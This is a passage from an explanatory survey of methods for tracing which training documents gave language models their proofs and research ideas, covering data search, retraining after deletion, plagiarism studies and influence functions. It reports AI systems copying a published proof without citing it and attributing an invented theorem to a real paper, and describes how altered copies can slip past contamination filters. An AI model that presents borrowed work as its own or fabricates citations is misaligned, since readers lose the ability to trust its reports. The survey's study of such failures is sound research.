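Famous quotations cause a similar problem. If a model quotes a well-known theorem, it could have learned the statement from any textbook, and the match doesn't show which textbook, if any, also supplied the proof. Lu and colleagues warn that the fragments they found may occur in several training documents, including some outside their corpus.

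A document can also match a response without having affected it. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) inserted batches of text at known points while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Soon after training on a batch, the model predicted it better than a model that had not been trained on it, but this advantage gradually disappeared. This result is an average over many documents, so the model could still have remembered a few of them.

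When Bordt and Pawelczyk added test questions with their answers to the training data, four copies raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. Repetition also made the effect last longer. An investigator who finds a match should therefore check how many copies there are and, if the order of the training data is public, how late in training they appeared.

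### Deleting text and retraining

An exact search shows whether a string is in the training data. Developers often assume that this also shows whether the model trained on the text. For example, when checking for leaked test questions, Meta looked for eight matching tokens for Llama 3, and OpenAI looked for 50 matching characters for GPT-4. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* tests this assumption by deleting text from the training data and retraining the model.

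The researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and collected the 50-token passages for which it produced the next 25 tokens exactly, 151,598 in all. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

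They then made the deletion stricter. The filter removed any 50-token stretch of the corpus that shared a run of n tokens with one of the passages, and they trained another model for each value of n:

| Shared run that triggers deletion | Share of corpus removed | Passages still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (an exact copy) | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
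| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

Models with 774 million and 2.8 billion parameters gave nearly the same results. The smallest model, with 304 million, completed 48% of its passages after exact deletion.

Near copies explain most of the completions that survived exact deletion. The researchers picked a few passages at random, searched the corpus for text that differed from them by fewer than 20 tokens, and found some in every case. One passage came from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Another page escaped the filter because it quoted the passage with an ellipsis and split "wherein" into two words. The completions that survived the strictest filter were mostly patterns, such as the alphabet or the ten times table.

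The researchers found no case in which a model produced a passage that was neither close to its training text nor a continuation of an obvious pattern. So a model's word-for-word completion of a long, unpredictable passage is still good evidence that it trained on something very similar, though not necessarily on that exact passage. The experiment could not test whether much larger models are better at reconstructing text from scattered pieces, and they may be.

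Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the exact-deletion test on their own model, which they trained on 210 billion tokens. They removed 1,000 passages, and the model still completed 74.4% of them. Many of the passages it had memorised were software licences or website boilerplate. These exist in many slightly different versions, which probably explains some of the increase over the original test.

These results are a problem for any definition that counts a text as part of the training data if it shares a run of n tokens with some document. With n = 50, the definition misses near copies from which a model can learn the text, while n = 5 catches nearly all of them but also flags almost a third of the corpus. No value in between avoids both problems, and the suitable value depends on the kind of text, such as a legal clause or a multiplication table.

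Someone could also exploit the definition on purpose. The researchers took recent texts of about 250 tokens and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, at different positions in each copy. After brief further training on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete one of the original texts word for word, although a search for any long phrase from it would have found nothing. Cutting a text into 25-token pieces was much less effective.

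The researchers conclude that ignoring other ways information can reach a model is a bigger problem than how overlap is measured. This applies even more to approaches, because a model can also learn them from paraphrases.

### Counting pairs of phrases

Search counts can also help to answer a broader question, which is whether a model's performance on a type of task follows the frequency of related text in its training data. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, call this relationship distributional memorization. They look for pairs of phrases with related meanings, one from a question and one from its correct answer, and count the documents that contain both:

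P(answer phrase | question phrase) = (count of the pair) / (count of the question phrase)

If 1,000 documents mention the Eiffel Tower and 600 of them also mention Paris, the estimated probability of "Paris" given "Eiffel Tower" is 0.6. Distributional memorization is the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities the model gives the same answer phrases. It is high if the model is most confident about the pairs that occur together most often. The two phrases can be far apart in a document, so the method captures associations that a search for one continuous string would miss.

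Wang and colleagues tested Pythia models on four tasks. The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, where it exceeded 0.35, and it grew with model size. On a broad exam of school and university subjects, the correlation was generally stronger for questions that needed knowledge than for those that needed reasoning. Translation and grade-school mathematics showed no significant correlation, but the larger models translated better in languages with more matching pairs in the training data. Wang and colleagues think the models learned a general skill from these documents instead of repeating their word associations.

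The mathematics result is weak evidence that models work out their own methods, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. Wang and colleagues therefore had to score how similar the models' reasoning was to a reference solution instead of scoring accuracy. The OLMo models they tested solved fewer than 8%. Models that can solve the problems might well depend more on worked examples in their training data.

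The counts also can't show which documents caused an answer, because a fact that is common in the corpus is also easy for other reasons. Wang and colleagues therefore used gradients to estimate the effect of up to 50 documents on each answer. Documents that contained both phrases had more estimated influence than those with only the answer phrase. This supports tracing a proof with infini-gram's AND searches, which can combine the problem's terms with the method's name.

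## Comparing ideas instead of wording

To match an approach across different wordings, an investigator first has to describe it without the wording. One way is to reduce it to a list of steps. For GPT-5's proof about parity checks, the list might be:

1. Give each point a variable that equals 1 if the point is in the clique and 0 if it isn't.
2. Write each check as a quadratic polynomial modulo 2.
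3. Add one linear equation that makes the number of points in the clique even, which rules out single points.
4. With r checks, the degrees of the equations add up to 2r + 1. If that is less than n, the Chevalley–Warning theorem gives a solution other than zero.
5. That solution is a clique that passes every check.

The investigator then searches for documents that might contain these steps, and someone who knows the field checks whether the steps correspond one to one. BM25 is good at finding papers that share technical terms, but authors may use different terms for the same idea. Guruswami and Gopalan asked about "clique-avoiding" codes, for example, while Alon's paper is called *Graph-Codes*. An embedding search can match related terms, but it may also rank a paper highly because it covers the same topic, even if its method is different. A language model can write its own queries, read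 the results and search again. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Sawhney and Sellke say this let them search with the statement of a problem instead of guessing the right phrase.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, automate the whole comparison for research proposals. A language model summarises each abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, proposed approach and research plan. A combined word and embedding search picks the five nearest documents, and a language model judges whether any of them agrees under each heading. Rarer agreements count for more:

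weight of a heading = −log₂(share of human papers that match a neighbour under it)

A heading's weight is 1 if half of the papers match under it, and 5 if only one in 32 does. This method suits broad comparisons of research plans, but it is less useful for tracing a proof because an abstract usually leaves out most of the steps.

### Experts who looked for plagiarism

Reviewers usually score AI-generated research ideas for novelty. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 experts to assume the ideas were plagiarised and look for the sources.

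The experts judged 50 documents, all written by language models. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them, new proposals about language processing, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used code from a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, in which experts rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. The other 14 were showcase examples: four proposals from Si's study and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that does research projects on its own. For the new proposals, each expert named a topic they knew well and chose three of five proposals on it to judge. The experts could count only sources available by April 2024, when Claude's training data ended.

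They scored each document on this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The method maps one to one onto methods in one or two closely related papers |
| 4 | A significant part of the method is a mixture of two or three earlier works |
| 3 | The method is fairly similar to existing ones but doesn't correspond exactly to a few papers |
| 2 | The document slightly resembles earlier papers and is mostly new |
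| 1 | The document is completely new |

Whenever an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the suspected source's authors and adjusted the score based on their reply. After this check, seven of the 50 documents had a 5 and five had a 4, for a total of 24%. Including cases where they could not reach the source's authors raises the figure to 36%. Only two documents scored 1.

The source authors lowered six other scores to 3 or 2, rejecting a third of the accusations they ruled on. The showcase examples did worse than the new proposals, with accusations confirmed for 5 of 14 compared with 7 of 36. The sample is small and was not drawn at random. Even for a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the overall 24% would run from about 14% to 37%.

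One of Si's showcase proposals is an example of a score of 5. It estimates how uncertain a language model is about its answers, and each component corresponds to a part of *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun. For example, the proposal's "resonance graph" corresponds to the paper's weighted adjacency matrix. Lin, Trivedi and Sun confirmed the match, which the reviewers in Si's study had missed. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work, but a model that has to produce a novel proposal might invent new terms without having learned to do this.

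### Why automated detectors failed

Si's code already includes a plagiarism filter. A language model searches Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for up to 100 related papers and compares the proposal with the ten most similar. The filter discards only about 1% of proposals, and it passed the proposals that the experts later scored 5.

To test such detectors on a larger sample, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 papers as disguised proposals. (Claude refused to do this.) They then measured how often two models detected the plagiarism:

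| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

They also tried 36 of the proposals on OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers partly by embeddings, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker. Neither detected any of the 36. On the documents with confirmed scores of 4 or 5, OpenScholar suggested the real source once and Turnitin never did.

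A detector has to find the source and then recognise the resemblance, so its success rate is roughly the product of two probabilities:

P(detect) = P(find the source) × P(recognise it once found)

Dividing the second row of the table by the first suggests that Claude found the source 58% of the time and GPT-4o 77%. Most failures therefore came from the search. Every proposal in the test was plagiarised, so a program that flagged everything as plagiarised would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how often these detectors would flag an original proposal.

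### The human baseline

The experts saw no human-written documents, so the study can't show how many of those they would have scored 4 or 5. Researchers constantly reuse methods, and a group extending its own last paper might well score a 5. A fair comparison would mix in human proposals on the same topics and in the same format, hide who wrote each one, and give the experts the same instructions. The source authors would then judge every accusation of borrowing. The 24% for AI would be striking if they confirmed borrowing in 5% of all the human proposals, but if they confirmed it in 20%, the AI figure would mostly reflect normal practice in the field.

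Telling experts to presume plagiarism probably raised the scores. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge this, but also argue that their figure is a lower bound because the experts had limited time to search. The rubric also treats borrowing as misconduct because the documents don't credit their sources, whereas a human who borrowed the same method would normally cite it. A citation matters for plagiarism but doesn't change where the approach came from, so a baseline for tracing approaches should record borrowing and citation separately.

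Zhong and colleagues provide part of a baseline. They compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that people published in 2026 in four areas of computer science, and compared those papers with each other. Weighted by rarity, 11% to 14% of a human paper's idea matched one of its nearest neighbours from the same year. AI proposals matched the 2026 papers only 18% as well on average. Researchers working at the same time therefore overlap noticeably in their ideas. But both comparisons were with papers from 2026, so they don't measure how much either group borrowed from earlier ones.

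The plagiarism study seems to have no direct replication or published reply. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) cites it as a reason to check AI-generated claims carefully. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) tested a related but different question. In it, 43 researchers carried out ideas written either by experts or by a language model, and reviewers scored the ideas before and after. Novelty scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. The larger drop is consistent with reviewers having overrated the AI ideas' novelty at first, but it doesn't show that those ideas came from existing papers.

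### Earlier solutions to Erdős problems

In mathematics, people usually check whether anyone has already published a solution. Thomas Bloom's online database listed 685 of 1,105 Erdős problems as open at the end of October 2025. Sawhney and Sellke explain that "open" roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and found none. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 before finding a solution in a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

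*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes using GPT-5 to search for a solution to every problem listed as open. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results for ten more. The references were generally accurate, although GPT-5 sometimes overrated partial progress. If a model had proved one of the ten solved problems before this search, the proof would probably have passed as new.

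This has happened with other problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Shurui Liu, 2026) describes a set of proofs that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced in January 2026. One solved Erdős problem 397, which turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A search of journals alone would miss a source like that.

Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia worked through 700 Erdős problems, and Liu reports that it solved four open ones autonomously. *From Solvers to Research* notes that the study counts contributions involving existing literature separately from other progress. Without that separation, readers would mistake finding old solutions for proving new theorems.

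### What a failed search is worth

The GPT-5 searches were part of the reason Bloom, Terence Tao and others began posting failed searches on the database's website. Sawhney and Sellke call a failed search a "soft certificate" that the published literature is unlikely to contain a solution.

As with a text search, the certificate's value depends on how often the search misses existing solutions. The 30% from the community register is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that an earlier solution exists. Suppose a search finds 68.5% of existing solutions, the rate at which GPT-4o detected disguised papers with Semantic Scholar. If it finds nothing, the chance of an earlier solution falls from 30% to about 12%. With Claude's rate of 51.3%, the chance falls to about 17%. Newer models probably search better, and an investigator can measure this by testing them on problems with known but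 obscure solutions.

Repeating the search helps only if the second search can find what the first one missed. Two independent searches at the higher rate would lower the chance of a miss to about 4%. But two language models may both miss an old paper that nobody has put online.

A judgment that a result is new can also be overturned later. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems for testing AI systems, dropped a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of questions in group theory, after a second review found the answer already in the literature. Counts of apparently new results in the register can fall for the same reason. Literature searches also miss unpublished work, which, according to Liu, some researchers suspect was the source of key ideas in results from OpenAI's Astra model.

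The solution to Problem 728 uses a familiar approach, although no earlier solution is known. The problem is to determine how far a + b can exceed n when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. The wording was vague, and the first AI proof, on 4 January 2026, solved only one reading of it. Two days later, the system had a proof of the version that forum participants agreed was intended. A search for earlier solutions also depends on which reading is chosen.

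That search found nothing. But *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* describes the proof's strategy as similar to earlier work by Erdős and by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. Like Pomerance's proof, it counts the carries when a number is added to itself in base p, and uses the fact that the digits of most numbers look random. It extends the method from blocks of consecutive numbers with a fixed length to blocks whose length grows with n. The general strategy therefore has a likely source in earlier work, but the extension to growing blocks does not.

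A tool that searches for proof techniques would address this more directly than one that searches for solutions. *From Solvers to Research* describes such a tool, PriorProof, which tests whether a technique occurs in a dated collection of formal proofs. A technique missing from that collection could still appear in an ordinary paper.

### Missing citations in First Proof

*First Proof Second Batch* tried to rule out known solutions by using ten research problems whose contributors had not yet published their solutions. It dropped one candidate problem after a language model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The models could still draw on related papers, however. Thirty referees judged 39 solutions from four AI systems and found missing or incorrect citations in more than half.

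The clearest case is a problem by the geometer Richard Schwartz, who had recently proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a smooth Möbius band. For First Proof, he asked for the same bound in a setting where the pieces of the strip can change shape, so that nobody could simply apply his theorem. He wrote beforehand that a correct solution unlike his own would greatly impress him.

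Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his published proof. One followed it line by line in places, used his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels T, B, D and H, and never cited him. Another used the same labels and cited two older papers on Möbius bands but not his. The third cited him only as background for a different part of the proof. The organisers comment that a human who submitted such work would be accused of plagiarism.

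Mossel calls this "automated plagiarism" because the way a model generates text can omit credit without anyone intending it. *From Solvers to Research* reports that the organisers have since made attribution a separate score in the third batch, alongside correctness and exposition.

The citations a model provides are unreliable evidence too. On another First Proof problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper by Larry Guth that contains no such theorem.

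### Shared mistakes and arbitrary choices

Schwartz's labels are better evidence of copying than his central argument, even though the argument matters far more to the proof. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of a feature's probability with copying to its probability without. That ratio is higher for the labels because any correct solution might need the argument, copied or not, but could use other letters.

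If 90% of independent solvers would use a certain step, a copy is at most about 1.1 times as likely to include it, so a match is almost no evidence of copying. If one independent solver in 1,000 would make a certain choice and half of all copies would preserve it, a copy is 500 times as likely to include it. Four different letters drawn at random would match a given four, in order, about once in 359,000 tries. That figure overstates the evidence from Schwartz's labels, because mathematicians choose letters for a reason (T and B might stand for top and bottom). But the labels appeared together with his terminology, and coincidence is not a plausible explanation for both.

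In the parity-check proof, the first two steps are an obvious way to turn the problem into algebra. Step 3 is slightly more informative, since a solver must exclude single points but has some choice in how to do it. In Problem 728, too, the problem encourages one of the steps. The AI proof uses the lemma that, for k consecutive whole numbers, the exponent of a prime p in their product is at most its exponent in k! plus its largest exponent in any one of them. When forum participants asked Pomerance about the problem, he replied that he could extend his old argument with an identical lemma. He may have seen it in the AI proof, but a number theorist working with consecutive numbers could easily have found it independently.

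Scholars who study how old texts were copied and passed down have long relied on this distinction. Two manuscripts may share a correct word because both scribes preserved what the author wrote, so the agreement is weak evidence of how the manuscripts are related. If they share a peculiar mistake, they probably descend from a common ancestor that contained it. Scholars disregard mistakes that scribes often make independently, such as skipping from one line to another that ends with the same word.

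Courts treat shared errors as evidence of copying for similar reasons. In *Feist v. Rural*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1991, a telephone company had planted fictitious listings in its directory, and four of them appeared in a rival's. Unlike real names and numbers, these could only have come from the company's directory. The rival still won because copyright did not protect the listings.

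First Proof contains a shared error of this kind. Two systems tried to prove an inequality about weighted sums of coin flips. Both relied on a comparison with simpler sums and an estimate for those sums, and both attributed the two results to papers that do not contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one system's comparison, and the other system's version was a slightly stronger form of an open conjecture. The agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other was a program from the University of California, Los Angeles, that used the same model, so the common source of the error was a model rather than a document.

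A model's repetition of a failed attempt can be evidence in the same way. Suppose a paper describes a failed attempt that used an odd auxiliary function, and a model tries the same function on the same problem before giving up. The problem didn't require that function, and working toward the right answer wouldn't explain the choice. An investigator can see this only in the model's drafts or reasoning, since a finished proof leaves out what failed.

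Natural dead ends are much weaker evidence. GPT-5 first asserted that about n parity checks were necessary, a guess that *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes as tempting. One of its failed arguments vaguely resembled a standard argument about linear codes and already contained the quadratic polynomials of the final proof. Other attempts included the polynomials but proved only weaker bounds. This looks more like working towards a proof than reciting one, though a model with poor recall of Alon's argument might produce similar attempts.

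### What a match leaves open

Even a confirmed one-to-one match doesn't show that a model learned the approach during training. Si's code retrieves papers from Semantic Scholar, then has Claude develop ideas from them. Just before writing the proposals, Claude may therefore have read some of the sources that Gupta and Pruthi's experts identified. The First Proof systems could also download papers while they worked. The organisers published the logs, so an investigator could check whether a system that used Schwartz's labels had opened his paper.

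When asked about a proposal, a model can fail to connect it with a paper in its training data. With no search tool, Claude detected only 1.3% of the disguised papers, although it had probably trained on many of them. Even if the steps in a proposal match those in a paper, the model may have learned the method from a different document.

Dates can at least rule a document out as a source. In August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a method that minimises a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper is about how large the steps can be if the improvement must never grow from one step to the next. The first version proved that steps up to 1/L are small enough, where L measures how quickly the slope can change. GPT-5 Pro proved this for steps up to 1.5/L, and a later version of the paper raised the limit to 1.75/L,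 the best possible value.

Bubeck argues in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that the paper was too recent to be in the training data, and he found no web search in the model's reasoning. The model's proof also differed from the one in the later version, which depends on a clever weighting of several inequalities. It was closer to the argument in the version he had supplied. This evidence makes it very unlikely that GPT-5 Pro took its proof from the later version. If a paper were old enough to be in the training data, its date would not settle whether the model took the proof from it or worked the proof out itself, and a closer comparison of the two proofs could show only how similar they are.

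## How influence functions estimate a document's effect

Retraining a large model without a paper would show whether the model needed that paper to find a proof, but this usually costs too much. Influence functions estimate the result of that retraining from the existing model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to measure how much each data point affects a fitted result, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to neural networks. The calculation requires the training documents and the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, so outsiders can't run it on a closed model.

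### From a document's weight to the query's loss

Training tries to reduce a loss. A language model's loss on a document is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the document's tokens, predicting each from the ones before it, so a lower loss means better prediction. If θ stands for all the parameters together, training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss over n documents:

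R(θ) = (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero, since otherwise a small change to the parameters would reduce the loss. The losses on individual documents usually still have nonzero gradients there, which point in different directions and add up to zero.

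Now give one document d a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε L(d, θ). Setting ε to −1/n removes d altogether. The pulls no longer cancel, and the minimum shifts by some amount Δ. The size of the shift depends on the Hessian, H, a table with a row and a column for every parameter. Each entry is the rate at which one parameter's gradient changes as another parameter increases, so the table describes how sharply the average loss curves in every direction. After a small shift Δ, the gradient of R has grown from zero to about HΔ. At the new minimum, this must balance the extra pull from d:

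HΔ + ε∇L(d) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts a document's pull on the parameters into a change in their values. Where the loss curves steeply, the same pull changes the parameters less, because moving them would quickly raise the loss on other documents. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

The last step goes from the parameters to the query q, the output whose origin the investigator is tracing. A small shift changes the query's loss by about ∇L(q) times Δ. Setting ε to −1/n gives the formula:

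rise in the query's loss without d ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

The result is large if training on the document and training on the query would move the parameters in similar directions, and if that movement would raise the loss on the other documents only slightly. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the query's probability, so a rise of 0.7 in the loss would about halve that probability. Most papers leave out the factor 1/n, which is the same for every document.

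Papers also use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of giving a document more weight on the query's loss, so a document that supports the query has a negative influence. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reverses the sign. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses the query's log-probability instead of its loss, which also gives supporting documents a positive influence. Below, a positive score means that removing the document should make the query less likely.

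### An example with three numbers

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 9, the model has a single parameter θ, and the loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives θ = 4. The gradient of the loss is θ − z, which is 3 for the number 1, 2 for the number 2 and −5 for the number 9. These gradients add up to zero because θ = 4 minimizes the average loss. The Hessian is 1 because the gradient rises by one when θ rises by one.

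Removing the 9 lowers the mean from 4 to 1.5, a shift of −2.5. The influence formula predicts a shift of (1/3) × (−5), or −1.67, which would put the mean at 2.33. The predicted shift is in the right direction but a third too small.

For a query at 8, the gradient is 4 − 8 = −4, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 would raise the query's loss by (1/3) × (−4) × (−5) ≈ 6.7. The loss actually rises from 8 to 21.1, an increase of 13.1. The estimate is too low partly because the formula divides by three, although only two numbers remain after the removal, and so predicts too small a shift in θ. The formula also treats the query's loss as a straight line, but the loss gets steeper as θ moves away from 8.

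The number 1 has a negative score for this query, −4, because it pulls the fit away from 8. Removing it does lower the query's loss, by 4.9.

Part of the error comes from having so little data. For a mean of n numbers, the predicted shift is (n − 1)/n of the true one, so with a million numbers it is almost exact. Language models are trained on plenty of data, but the formula has other problems when applied to them.

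### Why a repeated approach scores low

Adding copies of the 9 changes the picture:

| | One 9 | Two 9s | Fifty 9s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with all the data | 4 | 5.25 | 8.71 |
| Predicted shift from removing one copy | 1.67 | 0.94 | 0.006 |
| True shift from removing one copy | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.006 |
| True shift from removing every copy | 2.5 | 3.75 | 7.21 |

With two 9s, removing one moves the fit by 1.25, but removing both moves it by 3.75. With fifty, removing any one copy seems to make no difference, although removing all of them moves the fit from 8.71 to 1.5. For the query at 8, a single 9 has an influence score of 6.7, but when there are two, each has a score of 2.6.

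When a proof appears in fifty sets of lecture notes, each set can also get a low influence score. The model predicts each set well because it has learned from the others, so each has a small gradient. Removing one set would change the parameters little, since the other 49 would remain. Low scores for many matching documents are therefore poor evidence that a model derived an approach independently. A document is more likely to get a high score when it is the only one with that approach.

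Adding up the scores doesn't solve the problem, because with two 9s the predicted shifts add up to 1.9, about half of the true 3.75. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source library for attribution, states that the library's methods assume that removing a group has roughly the summed effect of removing each member. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) warns that summed scores don't equal a group effect. That warning applies to paraphrases of one proof. An investigator can use influence scores to find members of the group, but has to remove them together to measure their effect.

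### Approximating the Hessian

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, which no computer can store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided building it by calculating the query's half of the formula, H⁻¹∇L(q), through successive approximation, and then multiplying the result by each document's gradient. The approximation is done only once per query, however many documents there are, but for a large model it can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

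Gradient similarity replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. The score is the dot product of the query's gradient and the document's. This can change which document ranks first. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 100 and 1, and the query's gradient is (10, 3). Document A's gradient is (10, 0) and document B's is (0, 3). Gradient similarity gives A a score of 100 and B a score of 9. Dividing by the curvatures lowers A's score to 1 and leaves B's at 9. A might share with the query only a feature of all mathematical writing, such as its formatting commands, while B shares something that few documents have.

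Grosse and colleagues kept an approximate Hessian and still reached models with 52 billion parameters. Their method, EK-FAC, makes the Hessian smaller in two steps and then corrects it:

1. It ignores interactions between layers of the network, so each layer has its own, smaller Hessian.
2. It builds each layer's Hessian from two tables. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other records how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full Hessian would have 16 trillion entries. The two tables have 17 million.
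3. It measures the curvature again along the main directions of this approximation, which corrects some of the error from the second step.

The second step assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs, which is not generally true. Grosse and colleagues also calculated influence only through the layers that process each token separately. They held the attention layers fixed, although those layers carry information between tokens. They expect this to miss some patterns of influence. That could matter for a proof, where a step depends on statements many lines earlier.

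EK-FAC scores can be split into contributions from each layer of the model and each token of the document, so an investigator can see whether a 40-page paper's influence comes from the relevant lemma or from the acknowledgements. The split is only a rough guide, because the gradient at one token also reflects the text before and after it.

### Shrinking the gradients

After computing the query's half of the formula, one still has to compute a gradient for every document. Grosse and colleagues estimate that doing this for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining. To avoid repeating it for each query, they compressed the query gradients enough to hold hundreds of them in memory, then compared each document with all of them at once. They found that the compression caused negligible error. But in a small comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues, with 16 pairs of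 queries for each of four grammatical patterns, rankings from compressed query gradients had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from other versions of the same method. Leaving out the third step of EK-FAC barely changed the rankings, with correlations of at least 0.97. The comparison doesn't show which version was most accurate, but it shows that an apparently minor shortcut can change which documents rank highest.

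Another option is to store a compressed gradient for every document and reuse it for all later queries. Random projection multiplies the gradient by a table of random numbers to produce a much shorter list. After scaling, the product of two such lists approximates the product of the original gradients. *TRAK* (2023) uses this method, and its software generates the random table in pieces because a table that reduces 300 million numbers to 1,024 would take up more than a terabyte. LoGra, the method in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), uses two small tables for each layer instead of one huge one. LoGra was designed to help credit or pay the people whose data a model learned from, which is close to the purpose of tracing an approach.

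Too much compression hides the documents that matter. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that a data point's score with itself can shrink in proportion to the number of dimensions kept, while the limit on scores between unrelated points shrinks only with the square root of that number. If the projection keeps one dimension in 100, the signal may fall by a factor of 100 while the limit on the noise falls by only a factor of 10.

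Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combined several of these ideas in a method called TrackStar. They used it to score all 365 million documents in the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters. For each document, TrackStar does the following:

1. It computes the gradient and divides each entry by that entry's typical size, so that a few parameters with huge gradients don't dominate.
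2. It projects the result down to 65,536 numbers.
3. It corrects for curvature, using a table of how these numbers vary together across documents.
4. It scales the list to length 1.

At two bytes per number, the stored lists would take up about 48 terabytes. Uncompressed gradients would take up nearly 6 million terabytes.

In the third step, Chang and colleagues include gradients from the queries as well as the documents. Without the query gradients, the top results tended to be documents that only resembled the template of the questions. An investigator tracing a proof could similarly include unrelated proofs, so that features common to all proofs would count for less.

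The fourth step is normalisation, which is needed because documents with unusually large gradients, such as garbled text, otherwise appear among the top results for almost every query. It makes the score a cosine, which measures only whether two gradients point the same way. In the example with 1, 2 and 9, there is only one dimension, so a normalised score has to be 1 or −1. The 9 would get 1 and both other numbers would get −1, so the scores wouldn't show that the 9 has the largest effect. Normalised scores are useful for ranking documents, but they no longer predict how much a query's loss would rise.

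### Differentiating through training

All of these methods use only the finished model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) goes back through the whole training run and calculates how a small change in a document's weight would have affected every later update and, eventually, the model's output on the query. This gives an exact derivative without approximating the Hessian. Training twice on the same data can produce different models if the starting parameters or the order of documents differ, so other methods can at best predict an average over such runs. *MAGIC* fixes these choices and calculates the effect on one particular model, which is the more natural quantity to measure when someone wants to know where one particular proof came from.

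*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that MAGIC needs about as much compute for each query as training itself. MAGIC also requires a smooth training process, in which doubling a small change in a document's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training setups are not smooth, so developers have to adjust them beforehand. The derivative is exact, but the prediction still extends it in a straight line. So MAGIC would also predict 2.33 instead of 1.5 for the three numbers, and in the example with two 9s it would underestimate the effect of removing both.

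SOURCE is a compromise that takes less computation. It divides training into a few segments, treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each, and follows the document's effect from one segment to the next. Both methods need checkpoints saved during training. Few developers publish these, though Ai2 does for some of its open models. For other models, investigators can apply the two methods only to further training they run themselves.

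### Sampling nearby models, and imitating the scores

Bayesian influence functions don't need an inverse Hessian. The program makes many small random changes to the parameters, favouring settings with a low training loss, and records the loss on the document and on the query each time. The score is the covariance between these two losses. If they tend to rise and fall together, the score is positive and the document supports the query. In the three-number example, if a setting's probability is proportional to e raised to minus its total loss, the covariance between the losses on the 9 and the query at 8 is about 6.7, the same as the ordinary estimate. For a large model, the score depends on how far the program moves from the trained parameters and how many settings the available compute lets it try.

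*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) used this method to show that influence can change sign during training. A small network first learned to tell animals from plants and later mammals from birds. Training on "dog" helped it learn about "sparrow" in the first stage and hindered it in the second. A score from the finished model would therefore miss a document that helped early on, such as a textbook that introduced the algebra the model later needed for a proof.

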